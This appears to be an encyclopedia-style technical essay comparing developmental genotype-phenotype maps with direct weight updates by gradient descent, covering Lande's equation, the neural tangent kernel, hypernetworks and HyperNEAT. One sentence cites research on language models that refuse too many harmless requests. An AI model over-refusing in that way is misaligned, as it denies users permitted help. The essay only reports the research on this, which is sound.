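# Developmental genotype-phenotype maps versus direct weight updates in neural networks

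## Genomes, development and trained weights

A genotype-phenotype map is the process that turns an organism's inherited description, its genotype, into its phenotype, which is its body, brain and behavior. Natural selection and animal breeding work through this process by favoring some phenotypes over others, which makes the genes behind the favored ones more common in the next generation. An artificial neural network gets its behavior from a training algorithm, with no growing stage. The algorithm runs the network, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Biologists, researchers who evolve neural networks and people who try to forecast AI have compared the two processes. They disagree about what corresponds to what, and about whether a system that grows from a reused description ends up better organized, or harder to break,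 than one whose weights an algorithm adjusts directly.

### From genes to a body plan

The distinction between genotype and phenotype comes from the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who noticed early in the twentieth century that heritable factors and visible characteristics do not match up one to one. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, give the idea a formal version. Their map links each pair of genotype and environment to a set of possible phenotypes. It has to be a set because one genotype can produce several: in a population of genetically identical *E. coli* bacteria, fewer than one cell in a hundred falls at random into a dormant state in which it tolerates several antibiotics. Fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing, belongs to a phenotype in an environment. A genotype has fitness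 only at second hand, as an average over the phenotypes it may produce:

f(g, e) = Σ P(p | g, e) · f(p, e)

Here g is the genotype, e the environment, and the sum runs over the possible phenotypes p, each weighted by its probability P.

Selection therefore cannot favor either of two genotypes that give the same phenotypes with the same probabilities, even though their descendants may fare differently because the two can produce different variants when they mutate. The capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can act on is called evolvability. Selection also requires differences between individuals. Pope (2022) argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that no ancestral human had the abstract concept of spreading one's genes, so none could value spreading them more than a neighbor did, and selection could not favor that value.

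Real organisms develop over time, although the formal definition treats the phenotype as if it appeared all at once at birth. The early fruit fly embryo is the classic example of development. The mother deposits messenger RNA for a protein, Bicoid, at the head end of the egg. At this stage the embryo has many nuclei in a shared cytoplasm, so the protein spreads toward the tail and forms a gradient, high at the front and low at the back. The amount each nucleus takes up depends on its position. Bicoid switches on other genes, including *hunchback* and *giant*, whose products repress further genes. Pairs of these genes repress each other until the boundaries between the regions where they are active are sharp. Within about two hours the embryo has a pattern that foreshadows the head, thorax and abdomen. Embryos from mothers without a working *bicoid* gene have no head or thorax, and form a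 second set of tail structures at the front (Briscoe and Small, 2015, *Morphogen rules*).

The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed in the 1960s that cells read their position by detecting fixed concentrations. In his French Flag model, a cell becomes blue above one threshold, white below it, and red below the next. Experimental results do not fit the simple version of this model well. When researchers genetically flattened the Bicoid gradient, several target genes still formed boundaries in the right order, though in shifted places. Embryos whose peak Bicoid levels differed up to fivefold grew into fertile adults. *Getting the Measure of Positional Information* (Jaeger and Martinez-Arias, 2009) explains this robustness partly by the fact that Bicoid activates both *hunchback* and two repressors of *hunchback*, so extra activation also brings extra repression. In mutants that lack both repressors,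 the boundary shifts with the Bicoid level. Such resistance to disturbance is an example of canalization. Exactly how Bicoid conveys position remains an open question, according to the review *Patterning principles of morphogen gradients*.

The vertebrate neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, works in much the same way. A two- to threefold change in the concentration of the protein Sonic hedgehog switches cells from one type of neural progenitor to another, and the length of exposure also matters. In both tissues, the location of a boundary results from many genes interacting over time and is not stored in any one of them. A change in one gene can therefore move several boundaries at once. Geneticists call this pleiotropy, meaning that one gene affects several traits.

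### Weights, loss and one training step

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, and passes on a transformed version of the sum. About N² weights and one further parameter per neuron completely specify a fully connected network of N neurons (Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*), so a network of a thousand neurons needs about a million numbers.

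Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, that multiplies its input. If w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. Here it is −8, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, the output is 1.8, and the loss drops to 1.44. In a large network, backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one backward pass, and gradient descent updates all the weights together in the same way.

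Gradient descent is guided only by the loss on the training examples, so two settings of the weights that give identical outputs on all possible inputs have the same loss, however much they differ internally. Unlike selection, it doesn't need a population of differing individuals, because it computes from a single network which way each weight should move.

### Direct, indirect and developmental encodings

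Researchers in neuroevolution, who evolve neural networks by mutation and selection, must choose what the artificial genome contains. The obvious choice is a direct encoding, which lists all the weights, so that each gene sets one part of the phenotype. In an indirect encoding, the genes are instructions that the genotype-phenotype map reuses to make many parts. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) point out in *Born to Learn* that this reuse makes symmetry and repetition easy to express. A developmental encoding is an indirect encoding that builds the phenotype in a sequence of steps, as an embryo does.

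Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, built direct, static generative and developmental encodings for one simulated walking robot. The direct version copies the genome into the robot's controller, changing values only to keep them within bounds. The static generative version passes the genome through a fixed formula. In the developmental version, the genome sets the starting state of a small system whose parts repeatedly transform and influence their neighbors until the process stops and the controller is final. Indirect encodings are usually compressed, partly because evolutionary search tends to cope badly with large numbers of parameters, but here every genome and every controller had 34 numbers, so there was no compression. Reuse and compression are therefore separable, and one may have benefits that the other lacks.

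### Three properties that do not travel together

The hopes for indirect encoding concern three properties.

- **Modularity** is division into parts that interact strongly inside and weakly between. The parts may be groups of connections (modular wiring), separate jobs (modular function), or sets of traits that mutation changes independently of each other (modular variation).
- **Robustness** is how little performance falls after a stated disturbance, such as mutation, noise in the weights or damage.
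- **Entanglement** is a matter of internal organization: changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

An organism can be robust and modular in structure without being equally modular in how it varies. The fly embryo's body has distinct regions, but a change in Bicoid shifts several boundaries together. The embryo still survives large changes in Bicoid dose.

Robustness to one disturbance does not guarantee robustness to another. In Saad Saoud's robots, 91% of small mutations left a directly encoded controller viable, against 65% under the developmental encoding. Yet when a single module of the finished controller failed, the developmental controllers lost less fitness (0.36 against 0.49). These are medians over 30 runs on one small simulated task, so they are weak evidence about encodings in general. Still, they show that the claim "development gives robustness" is too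 vague to use unless it specifies the disturbance.

Entanglement is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on a judgment about which effects should be independent. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change hair color also change the foliage in the background. A factored representation would keep such independent capabilities apart. They distinguish entanglement from fracture, in which one concept is split into redundant pieces instead of having a unified representation. On their account, a weight that alters both sides of a symmetric face together is a good sign, since the two sides should share information. Both cases are pleiotropic, because one part of the network has several effects, but only the first counts as entangled, because hair color and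 foliage should vary independently.

### Encoding and update rule

The choice between a developmental encoding and direct weights is independent of the choice between selection and gradient descent. Animals combine development with selection, and most AI systems combine direct weights with gradient descent, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one difference to the other.

| | Selection among variants | Gradient descent |
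|---|---|---|
| **Direct encoding** | Neuroevolution with every weight in the genome | Ordinary deep learning |
| **Indirect encoding** | Animals; HyperNEAT | Hypernetworks |

HyperNEAT evolves a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that generates the weights of a larger one. A hypernetwork also generates another network's weights, but it usually learns by gradient descent. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) compare the hypernetwork to a genotype and the main network to a phenotype.

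Some systems fall into more than one category. In *Convolution by Evolution*, Fernando and colleagues (2016) evolved the structure of a CPPN-like generator and used gradient descent to train its weights. Animals also combine the two processes, since selection changes their genomes across generations while learning changes their synapses directly within a lifetime.

Fernando and colleagues report that HyperNEAT, when it evolved the weights of a standard five-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, reached only 50% accuracy after 2,500 generations, whereas backpropagation on the same kind of network reached 99.2%. The two methods differ in both encoding and update rule, so this comparison can't show which caused the gap. Ha and colleagues tested the combination missing from the table, an indirect encoding trained by gradient descent. On the same digits, their hypernetwork used 4,240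 parameters and a four-number code to generate the 12,544 weights that make up most of a small network. It scored 99.24%, against 99.28% for conventional training. The two studies used different networks and generators, so this is not a controlled test, but it does make the update rule a more likely cause of HyperNEAT's low accuracy than the indirect encoding. Selection doesn't always do badly, either. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) cites work in which neuroevolution performed comparably to reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, on several benchmarks.

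### The objective and the wiring

Experiments often also change the objective and the wiring. A loss or a breeder's goal rewards progress toward a fixed target, while other searches have no target. Wiring here means which connections exist and whether the network starts at full size or grows.

In their main example, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking whichever they found interesting. Its algorithm, NEAT, started from small networks and added neurons and connections over generations. To make the second, the researchers converted the evolved network into a dense layered form, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. The evolved network's internal structure was far more orderly. Both networks are CPPNs,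 so using a CPPN cannot by itself explain the difference. The update rule, the objective and the history of the wiring could each have contributed. Kumar and colleagues suspect the objective more than the algorithm, because earlier experiments that used NEAT to reach Picbreeder images as fixed targets produced more bloated networks than the originals.

Saad Saoud's design is much better controlled, with the same selection, objective, starting genomes and controller size throughout. The two conditions still differ in two ways. The developmental map needs about 3,072 arithmetic operations to build each controller, while the direct map needs none, and the same starting genomes produce different starting controllers under the two maps.

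### How direct is direct?

Weights affect behavior only indirectly, which complicates all such comparisons. A genome acts through development, wiring and neural activity, whereas a weight acts through neural activity alone. Gradient descent therefore skips the developmental stage, but the path from weights to behavior is still long and nonlinear, and one weight may contribute to thousands of different outputs. Pope's claim that gradient descent directly optimizes an AI's cognition is right by comparison with evolution but too strong if taken literally, since the algorithm changes the weights and only indirectly changes the computation that makes up the cognition.

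The encoding of ordinary networks is also less direct than the table suggests. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so a single parameter sets many connections. A recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step. Ha and colleagues describe their hypernetworks as a relaxed form of this weight-sharing, which places them on a continuum with ordinary networks. The comparison also depends on what counts as the phenotype. When a CPPN draws a skull, the phenotype is the image, but when a CPPN is used inside HyperNEAT, the phenotype is another network that has its own behavior.

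### What in a network corresponds to the genome?

People who reason from biology to AI have usually relied on one of two analogies. The first compares evolution to gradient descent and the evolved brain to the trained model. The genome then corresponds roughly to the weights, since evolution edits the genome as gradient descent edits the weights, and evolution's results are treated as evidence about training. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Pope quotes, argues this way. He notes that humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness, although evolution selected for nothing else, and infers that a trained AI will not necessarily try to minimize its loss.

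In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes prefers a second analogy. Using an agent that plays Pac-Man as his example, he compares the genome to the code for training and running the agent, a human's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent. In this analogy, the genome resembles the architecture, the initialization and the learning rule, and human engineers take the place of evolution. Pope agrees and adds that the genome has very few parameters compared with a brain or even a current network, and that parameter counts greatly affect how systems learn.

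One reader challenged Pope to imagine a snake of human intelligence growing up in human society. Pope agreed that it would probably value very different things, because its genes would give it different reward circuitry. This concedes that the genome contributes a good deal, but it broadly fits the second analogy, since a reward function is part of the code. Zador's position lies between the two. In his view, training an artificial network has to accomplish both what evolution did for an animal and what the animal then learns, so "supervised learning" is about as accurate or inaccurate a name for it as "supervised evolution" would be.

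Whether weights are compared to genes or to synapses determines which biological facts are relevant to a trained network. If weights are like genes, pleiotropy is a guide to what happens when training changes a weight. If weights are like synapses, the proper comparison is with the side effects of learning, and a mutation is more like a change to the learning rate or the number of layers. HyperNEAT and hypernetworks fit a narrower analogy that requires fewer assumptions, in which the genome corresponds to a generator of weights. Both systems contain such a generator, which researchers can inspect and vary.

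## How a round of selection and a gradient step change a trait

Selection changes traits through genes, and gradient descent changes them through weights. For small changes, both follow almost the same equation, in which the change in the traits equals the pressure on them multiplied by a matrix. The matrix depends on how sensitive each trait is to each gene or weight, so it shows when pressure on one trait will also change another.

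### The response to selection

Breeders have long predicted change in a single trait by multiplying two numbers. Suppose the cattle a farmer breeds from stand 5 cm taller than the herd average, and heritable differences account for 40% of the variance in height. Their offspring will then average about 2 cm above the herd. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published a version for several traits at once:

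Δz̄ = G β

Here Δz̄ is the change in the trait means over one generation. The selection gradient β is the slope of relative fitness on each trait, with the other traits held fixed. G is the genetic covariance matrix. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* writes it out in full, with the genetic variance of each trait on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between pairs of traits in the other entries. When the covariance between two traits is not zero, selection on one also changes the other, which geneticists call a correlated response.

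The derivation is short. It starts from the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses to compare selection with learning algorithms. Let w be an individual's relative fitness, scaled to average 1, and let a be the part of its traits that it passes on to its offspring on average. Weighting each parent by its fitness changes the mean of a by

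E(w a) − E(a) = Cov(w, a)

A linear regression of fitness on the traits gives w = 1 + β·(z − z̄) + residual. Each trait is the sum of its heritable part and a remainder uncorrelated with that part, so Cov(z, a) = Cov(a, a) = G. If the residual is also uncorrelated with a, then Cov(w, a) = Gβ.

In *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out that the single-trait equation relies strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe directly. The derivation also leaves out the Price equation's second term, which covers changes that arise during transmission, such as mutations biased in one direction.

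In Lande's theory, β is also the slope of log mean fitness with respect to the mean trait, as *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* notes. A population therefore climbs a fitness surface much as gradient descent moves down a loss surface, except that G changes the length and direction of each step.

### Where the covariances come from

Lande's equation takes G as given. Milocco and Uller (2026), in *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, derive it from development. They treat a growing organism as a system of differential equations with parameters, such as the diffusion rate of a signaling molecule, and calculate how far every trait moves when one parameter changes slightly. Set side by side, one column per parameter, these sensitivities form a matrix J. A small change δ in the parameters changes the traits by Jδ. If the parameters vary across a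 population with covariance matrix S, the traits vary with covariance

G = J S Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. J describes development and S describes the population.

In Milocco and Uller's version, S lists the contribution of each gene. Each gene contributes a variance of 2pqγ², where p and q are the frequencies of its two variants and γ is how much the parameter changes when one variant replaces the other. This requires small effects, random mating and genes that are inherited independently. Genes must also affect the developmental parameters additively, so that any curvature lies in the step from parameters to traits.

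In a test of this result on a simulated network of two genes that repress each other, G predicted the direction of change over one generation of selection well. Biologists who cannot measure G often use the total covariance of the traits instead, which includes environmental effects. The total covariance predicted the direction poorly when one genetic variant was rare.

The columns of J often point in similar directions. In a more detailed model of tooth development, Milocco and Uller perturbed eight parameters and measured the positions of two cusps. Four govern how an activator and an inhibitor spread and react, and changing any of them moved the cusps in much the same way. Three others, including the stiffness of the surrounding tissue and the rate of protein breakdown, formed a second group with similar effects, although they have no obvious role in common. Mutations in different genes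 can therefore produce the same combination of trait changes, and G reflects that pattern. Similarly, in fly wings, the dimensions that development makes most variable also have the most genetic variation (*Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* reviews the studies).

Sometimes no available gene can move the traits in a given direction. G is then singular, and selection in that direction produces no response. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) finds that a matrix like G, derived from a model of how brain and body grow, is necessarily singular over long-term evolution. The outcome of evolution then depends on its starting point. The result assumes clonal reproduction and rare, weak mutations.

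### A gradient step has the same form

For a neural network, let J contain the sensitivity of each output to each weight. Let p be the negative slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is the direction the loss pushes them. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by η Jᵀp. To first order, this changes the outputs by

Δf = η J Jᵀ p

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the matrix J Jᵀ the neural tangent kernel. The equation for a gradient step has the same structure as the equation for selection, which contains J S Jᵀ, except that p replaces β and η replaces S. Gradient descent changes outputs as selection would change traits in a population where every gene had the same variance and no two genes varied together.

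The network in the earlier example has one weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a target of 3. Its output is twice the weight, so J is 2, and the slope of the squared error gives a pressure of 4. With a step size of 0.05, the formula gives a rise of 0.05 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, which matches the change from 1 to 1.8 calculated directly. The kernel also applies to inputs that weren't used in the training step. For an input of 1, the sensitivity is 1, so the same step raises the output by 0.05 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 0.4. Training on one input changes the output for the other because both outputs depend on the same weight.

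Language models need one more matrix because their outputs are probabilities, which must add up to 1. A formula from Ren and Sutherland splits the effect of training on one example on the model's output for another into three factors. The first is the gradient of the loss with respect to the trained example's raw scores. The second is the kernel, which determines how that gradient changes the other example's scores. The third is the extra matrix, which converts those score changes into changes in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to models that refuse too many harmless requests.

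Both G and the kernel are symmetric, so one unit of pressure on trait 1 moves trait 2 as much as one unit on trait 2 moves trait 1. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses this symmetry to reason about which training examples will disturb a model's prior knowledge. One trait may still affect the other more than the reverse if the pressures on them differ.

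### An indirect encoding adds a matrix

With an indirect encoding, the genes set the weights and the weights set the behavior. Let H be the sensitivity of the weights to the genes, and keep J for the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. The chain rule multiplies them, so the sensitivity of the outputs to the genes is JH. The matrix for selection becomes

G = J H S Hᵀ Jᵀ

and the kernel for gradient descent becomes J H Hᵀ Jᵀ. Littwin, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks*, derive a kernel of this form for hypernetworks. With a direct encoding H is the identity matrix and drops out, but J remains. Direct encoding therefore does not prevent side effects. It removes only those that the generator adds.

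H can also make some changes impossible. The hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues has about one parameter for every three weights it generates, so a small step can move those weights in at most about a third of the possible independent directions. Whether this helps depends on which weights the hypernetwork ties together. Tying weights that should vary separately adds side effects that would not occur if the weights were trained directly.

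### Two traits and two genes

A small example separates the effect of the map from the effect of the update rule. Two genes, g₁ and g₂, determine two traits through z = A g, with

A = [[1, 0.2], [1, −0.2]]

The first gene raises both traits equally. The second raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2, but only a fifth as strongly. If both genes vary independently with a variance of 1, then S is the identity matrix and

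G = A Aᵀ = [[1.04, 0.96], [0.96, 1.04]]

| Pressure on traits 1 and 2 | Change in traits 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.04, 0.96) |
| (6.5, −6) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

A breeder who selects only for trait 1 changes trait 2 almost as much. Very weak selection is enough to change both traits together, but to change trait 1 alone, the breeder has to select strongly for it and almost as strongly against trait 2.

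If gradient descent adjusts the genes instead, with a step size of 1 and the same pressure, (1, 0), the genes change by Aᵀ(1, 0) = (1, 0.2) and the traits by A(1, 0.2) = (1.04, 0.96). The side effect is the same as under selection. If gradient descent could adjust the traits directly, the same pressure would change them by (1, 0), with no side effect. The side effect disappears only when the map is removed, so in this example the entanglement comes from the map rather than the optimizer.

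The side effect also depends on how much each gene varies. If g₂ had 25 times the variance of g₁, the two genes' contributions to the covariance would cancel, and selection on trait 1 would leave trait 2 unchanged. In gradient descent, a change of units alone can remove the side effect. If g₂ is measured in units five times as large, its effects per unit become 1 and −1, and the kernel becomes [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. The side effect disappears even though the genes can still produce the same set of traits. The change of units does not affect selection, because the measured variance of g₂ shrinks to compensate. How engineers scale a network's parameters is therefore part of its map, whereas the units used to measure a gene are not part of the organism's.

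Whether the side effect lasts depends on the objective. Suppose the goal is to raise trait 1 to 1 and keep trait 2 at 0, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the traits from (0, 0) to (0.52, 0.48). Later steps lower trait 2 slowly because the genes have little effect on the difference between the traits. It takes 57 steps to bring trait 2 below 0.05. If the loss ignores trait 2, nothing corrects it, and it ends at about 0.92.

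### Where the parallel fails

**Selection reduces the variation it depends on.** G depends on the variation present in the population. As Frank describes, strong selection quickly makes the better variants common, which reduces the variance and slows further change in the same direction until mutation or other processes restore the variance. By the formula 2pqγ², a gene with two equally common variants contributes about 25 times as much variance as it does once one variant has fallen to 1%. Gradient descent does not depend on variation in a population. Its kernel also changes during training, but because the sensitivities J change. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) emphasizes that development itself evolves, so J can change in evolution too.

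Fitness is a single number, so when an animal with excellent eyesight dies young of an infection, its low fitness doesn't show which trait failed. The slope of fitness with respect to eyesight appears only statistically, because over many individuals, those with better eyesight leave more offspring on average. Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single pass. Estimating those slopes by changing each weight in turn and measuring the loss again would take about a million evaluations per step for a network with a million weights.

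**Recombination has no counterpart in a gradient step.** Sexual reproduction can bring together useful variants that arose in different individuals. It also breaks up combinations of genes, which helps justify treating the genes' contributions to G as independent. A gradient step changes all the weights of one network together. Some evolutionary algorithms include recombination, so this is a difference between update rules, not between biology and computing.

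**Both equations are linear approximations.** If an output is the product of two weights that both equal 1, adding 0.01 to each raises the output by 0.0201, close to the linear prediction of 0.02. Adding 1 to each raises it by 3, not the predicted 2. Earlier work with the tooth model that Milocco and Uller use showed that the breeder's equation can fail even in the short term when the genotype-phenotype map is nonlinear.

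How well the approximation holds for networks depends on their size and on how far training moves their weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but in real networks it changes. The linear approximation works surprisingly well for pretrained large language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most fine-tuning methods keep a model close enough to its starting weights for a linear description, and that an explicit penalty on distance from those weights can ensure this. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel does change during fine-tuning, but its directional structure changes very little.

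Indirect encodings make the approximation less reliable. An ordinary network's training behavior becomes linear as the network gets wider, but Littwin and colleagues proved that a hypernetwork's does so only if the network it generates is also wide. If the generated network has H layers of fixed width, nonlinear terms up to order H can remain however wide the hypernetwork becomes. In their experiments on predicting the rotation of images, hypernetworks that generated deeper networks trained more slowly and scored lower on test data. A description of side effects based on one small step is therefore less reliable for a generated network than for a wide, directly trained one.

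### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

A stronger result than this similarity of form exists for a very simple kind of evolution. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network with no population. At each step, a mutation adds a small random number to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the mutation stays. If it rises by ΔU, the mutation stays with probability e^(−kΔU), where a larger k means stricter selection. As the mutations become very small, the weights x follow

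dx/dt = −(kσ²/2) ∇U + noise

where σ is the typical size of the change to one weight, ∇U is the gradient of the loss, and the noise has variance σ² for each weight. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of kσ²/2 and added noise. The reason is simple: mutations are equally likely to point uphill and downhill, but uphill ones survive less often, so on average the network drifts down the slope. If selection rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the drift still follows the gradient but at a speed that does not depend on how steep it is, like a form of gradient descent that engineers call clipped.

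The proof depends on these conditions:

- The loss is a fixed function of the weights, with no changing environment and no competitors.
- Mutations are random, symmetric around zero and independent across weights.
- Mutations are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear over each of them, and when k is finite, kΔU must be small as well.
- The wiring stays the same.

Even then, a single run can look quite unlike gradient descent. The match appears in the average over many runs from the same starting weights, and when k is finite, smaller mutations do not reduce the noise relative to the drift. Strictly, the average network follows the gradient averaged over all the runs. This equals the gradient at the average network only if the runs stay close together or the loss is quadratic.

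Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely tracked gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. With larger mutations, the correspondence broke down, though the networks could still learn. With very large mutations, they stopped learning.

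According to the same theory, a proposed mutation under strict selection moves the network about 0.4σ down the slope on average, counting rejected mutations as no movement. But a mutation to all 7,489 parameters has a typical length of about 87σ, so nearly all of its length is in directions that do not help. A gradient step of the same length would go entirely downhill.

Where the conditions of this result hold, mutation and selection lead on average to the same weights as gradient descent. If evolved networks are better organized than trained ones, the difference would then have to come from noise in individual runs or from something other than the update rule. Whitelam and colleagues exclude mutations that change the wiring and populations whose members interact. The theorem does not cover Picbreeder's wiring or its objective, so Picbreeder's orderly skull network does not contradict the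 result.

### What the Price equation adds

Frank reaches a more general result by a different route. Starting from the Price equation, he writes the change in parameters as

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

where f is a force, usually the slope of performance, M is a matrix that rescales it, b covers systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection M is the covariance matrix of the population. In gradient descent it is the step size times the identity matrix. In Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, M is the inverse of that curvature. The widely used optimizer Adam rescales each weight using its past gradients and adds momentum.

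Frank's law covers far more cases than the theorem of Whitelam and colleagues, but it implies less about each. Their theorem predicts the path a particular process will follow, and a simulation could have refuted it. Frank calls his law "simply a notational partition of change", so it holds whatever happens and cannot predict that two processes will produce similar networks.

A round of selection and a gradient step differ largely in where M comes from. In natural selection, M depends on the variation the population contains, whereas an engineer can choose it. In the two-trait example, Newton's method corrects for the map, which is the same as before. With a loss that counts both traits equally, it changes the genes by (0.5, 2.5) in response to the pressure (1, 0), so trait 1 moves by exactly 1 and trait 2 doesn't change.

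CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, can learn a similar correction without calculating a gradient. It draws a population of variants around a current best guess, ranks them, and then spreads the next batch widely in directions where the performance surface is flat and narrowly where it bends sharply. Frank notes that, unlike natural selection, it also maintains enough variance to keep the search moving. In the two-trait example, its mutations would eventually vary g₂ about five times as widely as g₁, the ratio at which the side effect disappears.

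## How HyperNEAT and other indirect encodings build a network

HyperNEAT uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) to calculate each connection's weight from the positions of the two neurons it joins. The weights tend to form smooth or repeating patterns, which helps with tasks whose solutions are regular but is a hindrance when a task needs exceptions.

### Patterns without growth

Stanley's *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006) replaces the embryo's chemical gradients with ready-made coordinates. The genotype is a function that takes a position and returns a value, such as the brightness of a pixel. Evaluating it at every position gives the whole pattern.

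The function is itself a network of simpler functions. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies its own function to the total. A Gaussian node, e^(−x²), returns the same value at x and −x, so it produces symmetry, like that between the left and right sides of a body. A sine node repeats its values along an axis, which produces repeated segments. A sigmoid node rises from low to high along an S-shaped curve, and a large input weight makes the rise steep enough to form a boundary between two regions.

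Feeding one node into another combines their effects. For example, the function sin(10e^(−x²)) has stripes that mirror each other around the center, because the sine receives the same input at x and −x. If a later node also receives x itself, the stripes can change gradually from one side to the other. In *HyperENTM*, Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi (2017) compare this varied repetition to the fingers of a hand.

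The order in which the functions feed into each other replaces the order of events in an embryo. Nodes near the input lay out the main axes, and later nodes add detail within them. Nothing grows, so a CPPN is an indirect encoding but not a developmental one. The value at each position does not depend on the value at any other, so a program can restore a damaged part of the pattern exactly by evaluating the function there again. But unlike in the fly embryo, neighboring parts cannot influence each other as they form.

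### From positions to weights

HyperNEAT, which Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) present in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, uses a CPPN to generate connection weights instead of pixels. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter places neurons at fixed coordinates and chooses which are inputs and which are outputs. The layout should reflect the task. In checkers, for example, neurons for adjacent squares should be next to each other.
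2. For every possible connection, the program feeds the CPPN the positions of the two neurons, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂).
3. The CPPN's output becomes the weight of that connection. If the output is smaller than a set threshold, the program leaves the connection out.
4. The finished network attempts the task and receives a fitness score.
5. An algorithm called NEAT selects the CPPNs whose networks scored well, mutates and recombines them, and returns to step 2.

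NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, originally evolved ordinary networks with a direct encoding. Because its networks grow by mutation, two parents may have different structures, which makes recombination difficult. NEAT numbers each new gene in order of appearance to match genes with a common origin. It also groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their species, which gives a new node time to become useful before its network competes with the whole population. In HyperNEAT, only the CPPN grows this way, and the network it generates keeps the same neurons throughout.

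Because the genome describes a pattern, its size does not have to grow with the number of connections. Stanley and colleagues evolved networks with more than eight million connections for a visual task.

### Sixteen weights from two numbers

Suppose a network has four inputs and four outputs, and each layer has neurons at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. A single Gaussian node can generate all the weights:

w = a e^(−(x₁ − x₂)²/s²)

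Here x₁ is the position of the input, x₂ that of the output, a the largest weight and s the width of the curve. With s = 2/3, which is also the distance between neighboring neurons, the weights in units of a are:

| | Output at −1 | Output at −1/3 | Output at 1/3 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input at −1** | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **Input at −1/3** | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| **Input at 1/3** | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
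| **Input at 1** | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 |

Two numbers set 16 weights. Each output depends mostly on the input opposite it and less on that input's neighbors, and this region of influence is the output's receptive field. Doubling s raises the weights from neighbors to 0.78a and those from two places away to 0.37a, so every receptive field widens at once. In a direct encoding, the same change would require mutations in 12 genes. The price is that H, the matrix of the weights' sensitivities to the genes, has 16 rows but only two columns, so a small mutation can move the weights in only two of 16 independent directions. (In a real CPPN, s corresponds to two input weights, 1/s and −1/s. A mutation to just one of them would also shift the receptive fields toward the center or away from it.)

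Suppose the task needs the weight from the input at −1/3 to the output at 1/3 to be −a, with the other weights unchanged. No values of a and s can do this, because they give all six pairs of neighbors the same weight, so the CPPN needs another node. A second Gaussian node that receives both positions, each with a weight of 3, responds wherever x₁ + x₂ = 0. An output weight of −1.37a then makes the desired change but lowers three other weights by the same amount. The node could single out one connection by giving x₁ a weight of 3 and x₂ a weight of 12, and subtracting 3 from the total. Evolution would have to get these three numbers and the output weight nearly right, and the steps on the way might lower fitness, whereas a direct encoding needs only one mutation to one gene.

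In *Unsupervised Feature Learning through Divergent Discriminative Feature Accumulation*, Szerlip, Morse and colleagues (2014) show the same contrast in a larger pattern of 784 weights, before and after mutation. A HyperNEAT mutation bends the pattern but preserves its geometry, while random changes to individual weights break it up. They note that a gradient descent step can also make the pattern less regular, even when it reduces the error.

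The formula can also use a and s to set the 10,000 weights of a network with 100 neurons in each layer over the same range. But this larger network may behave differently from the small one, because each receptive field includes many more neurons and an output near the middle receives about 32 times as much total weight.

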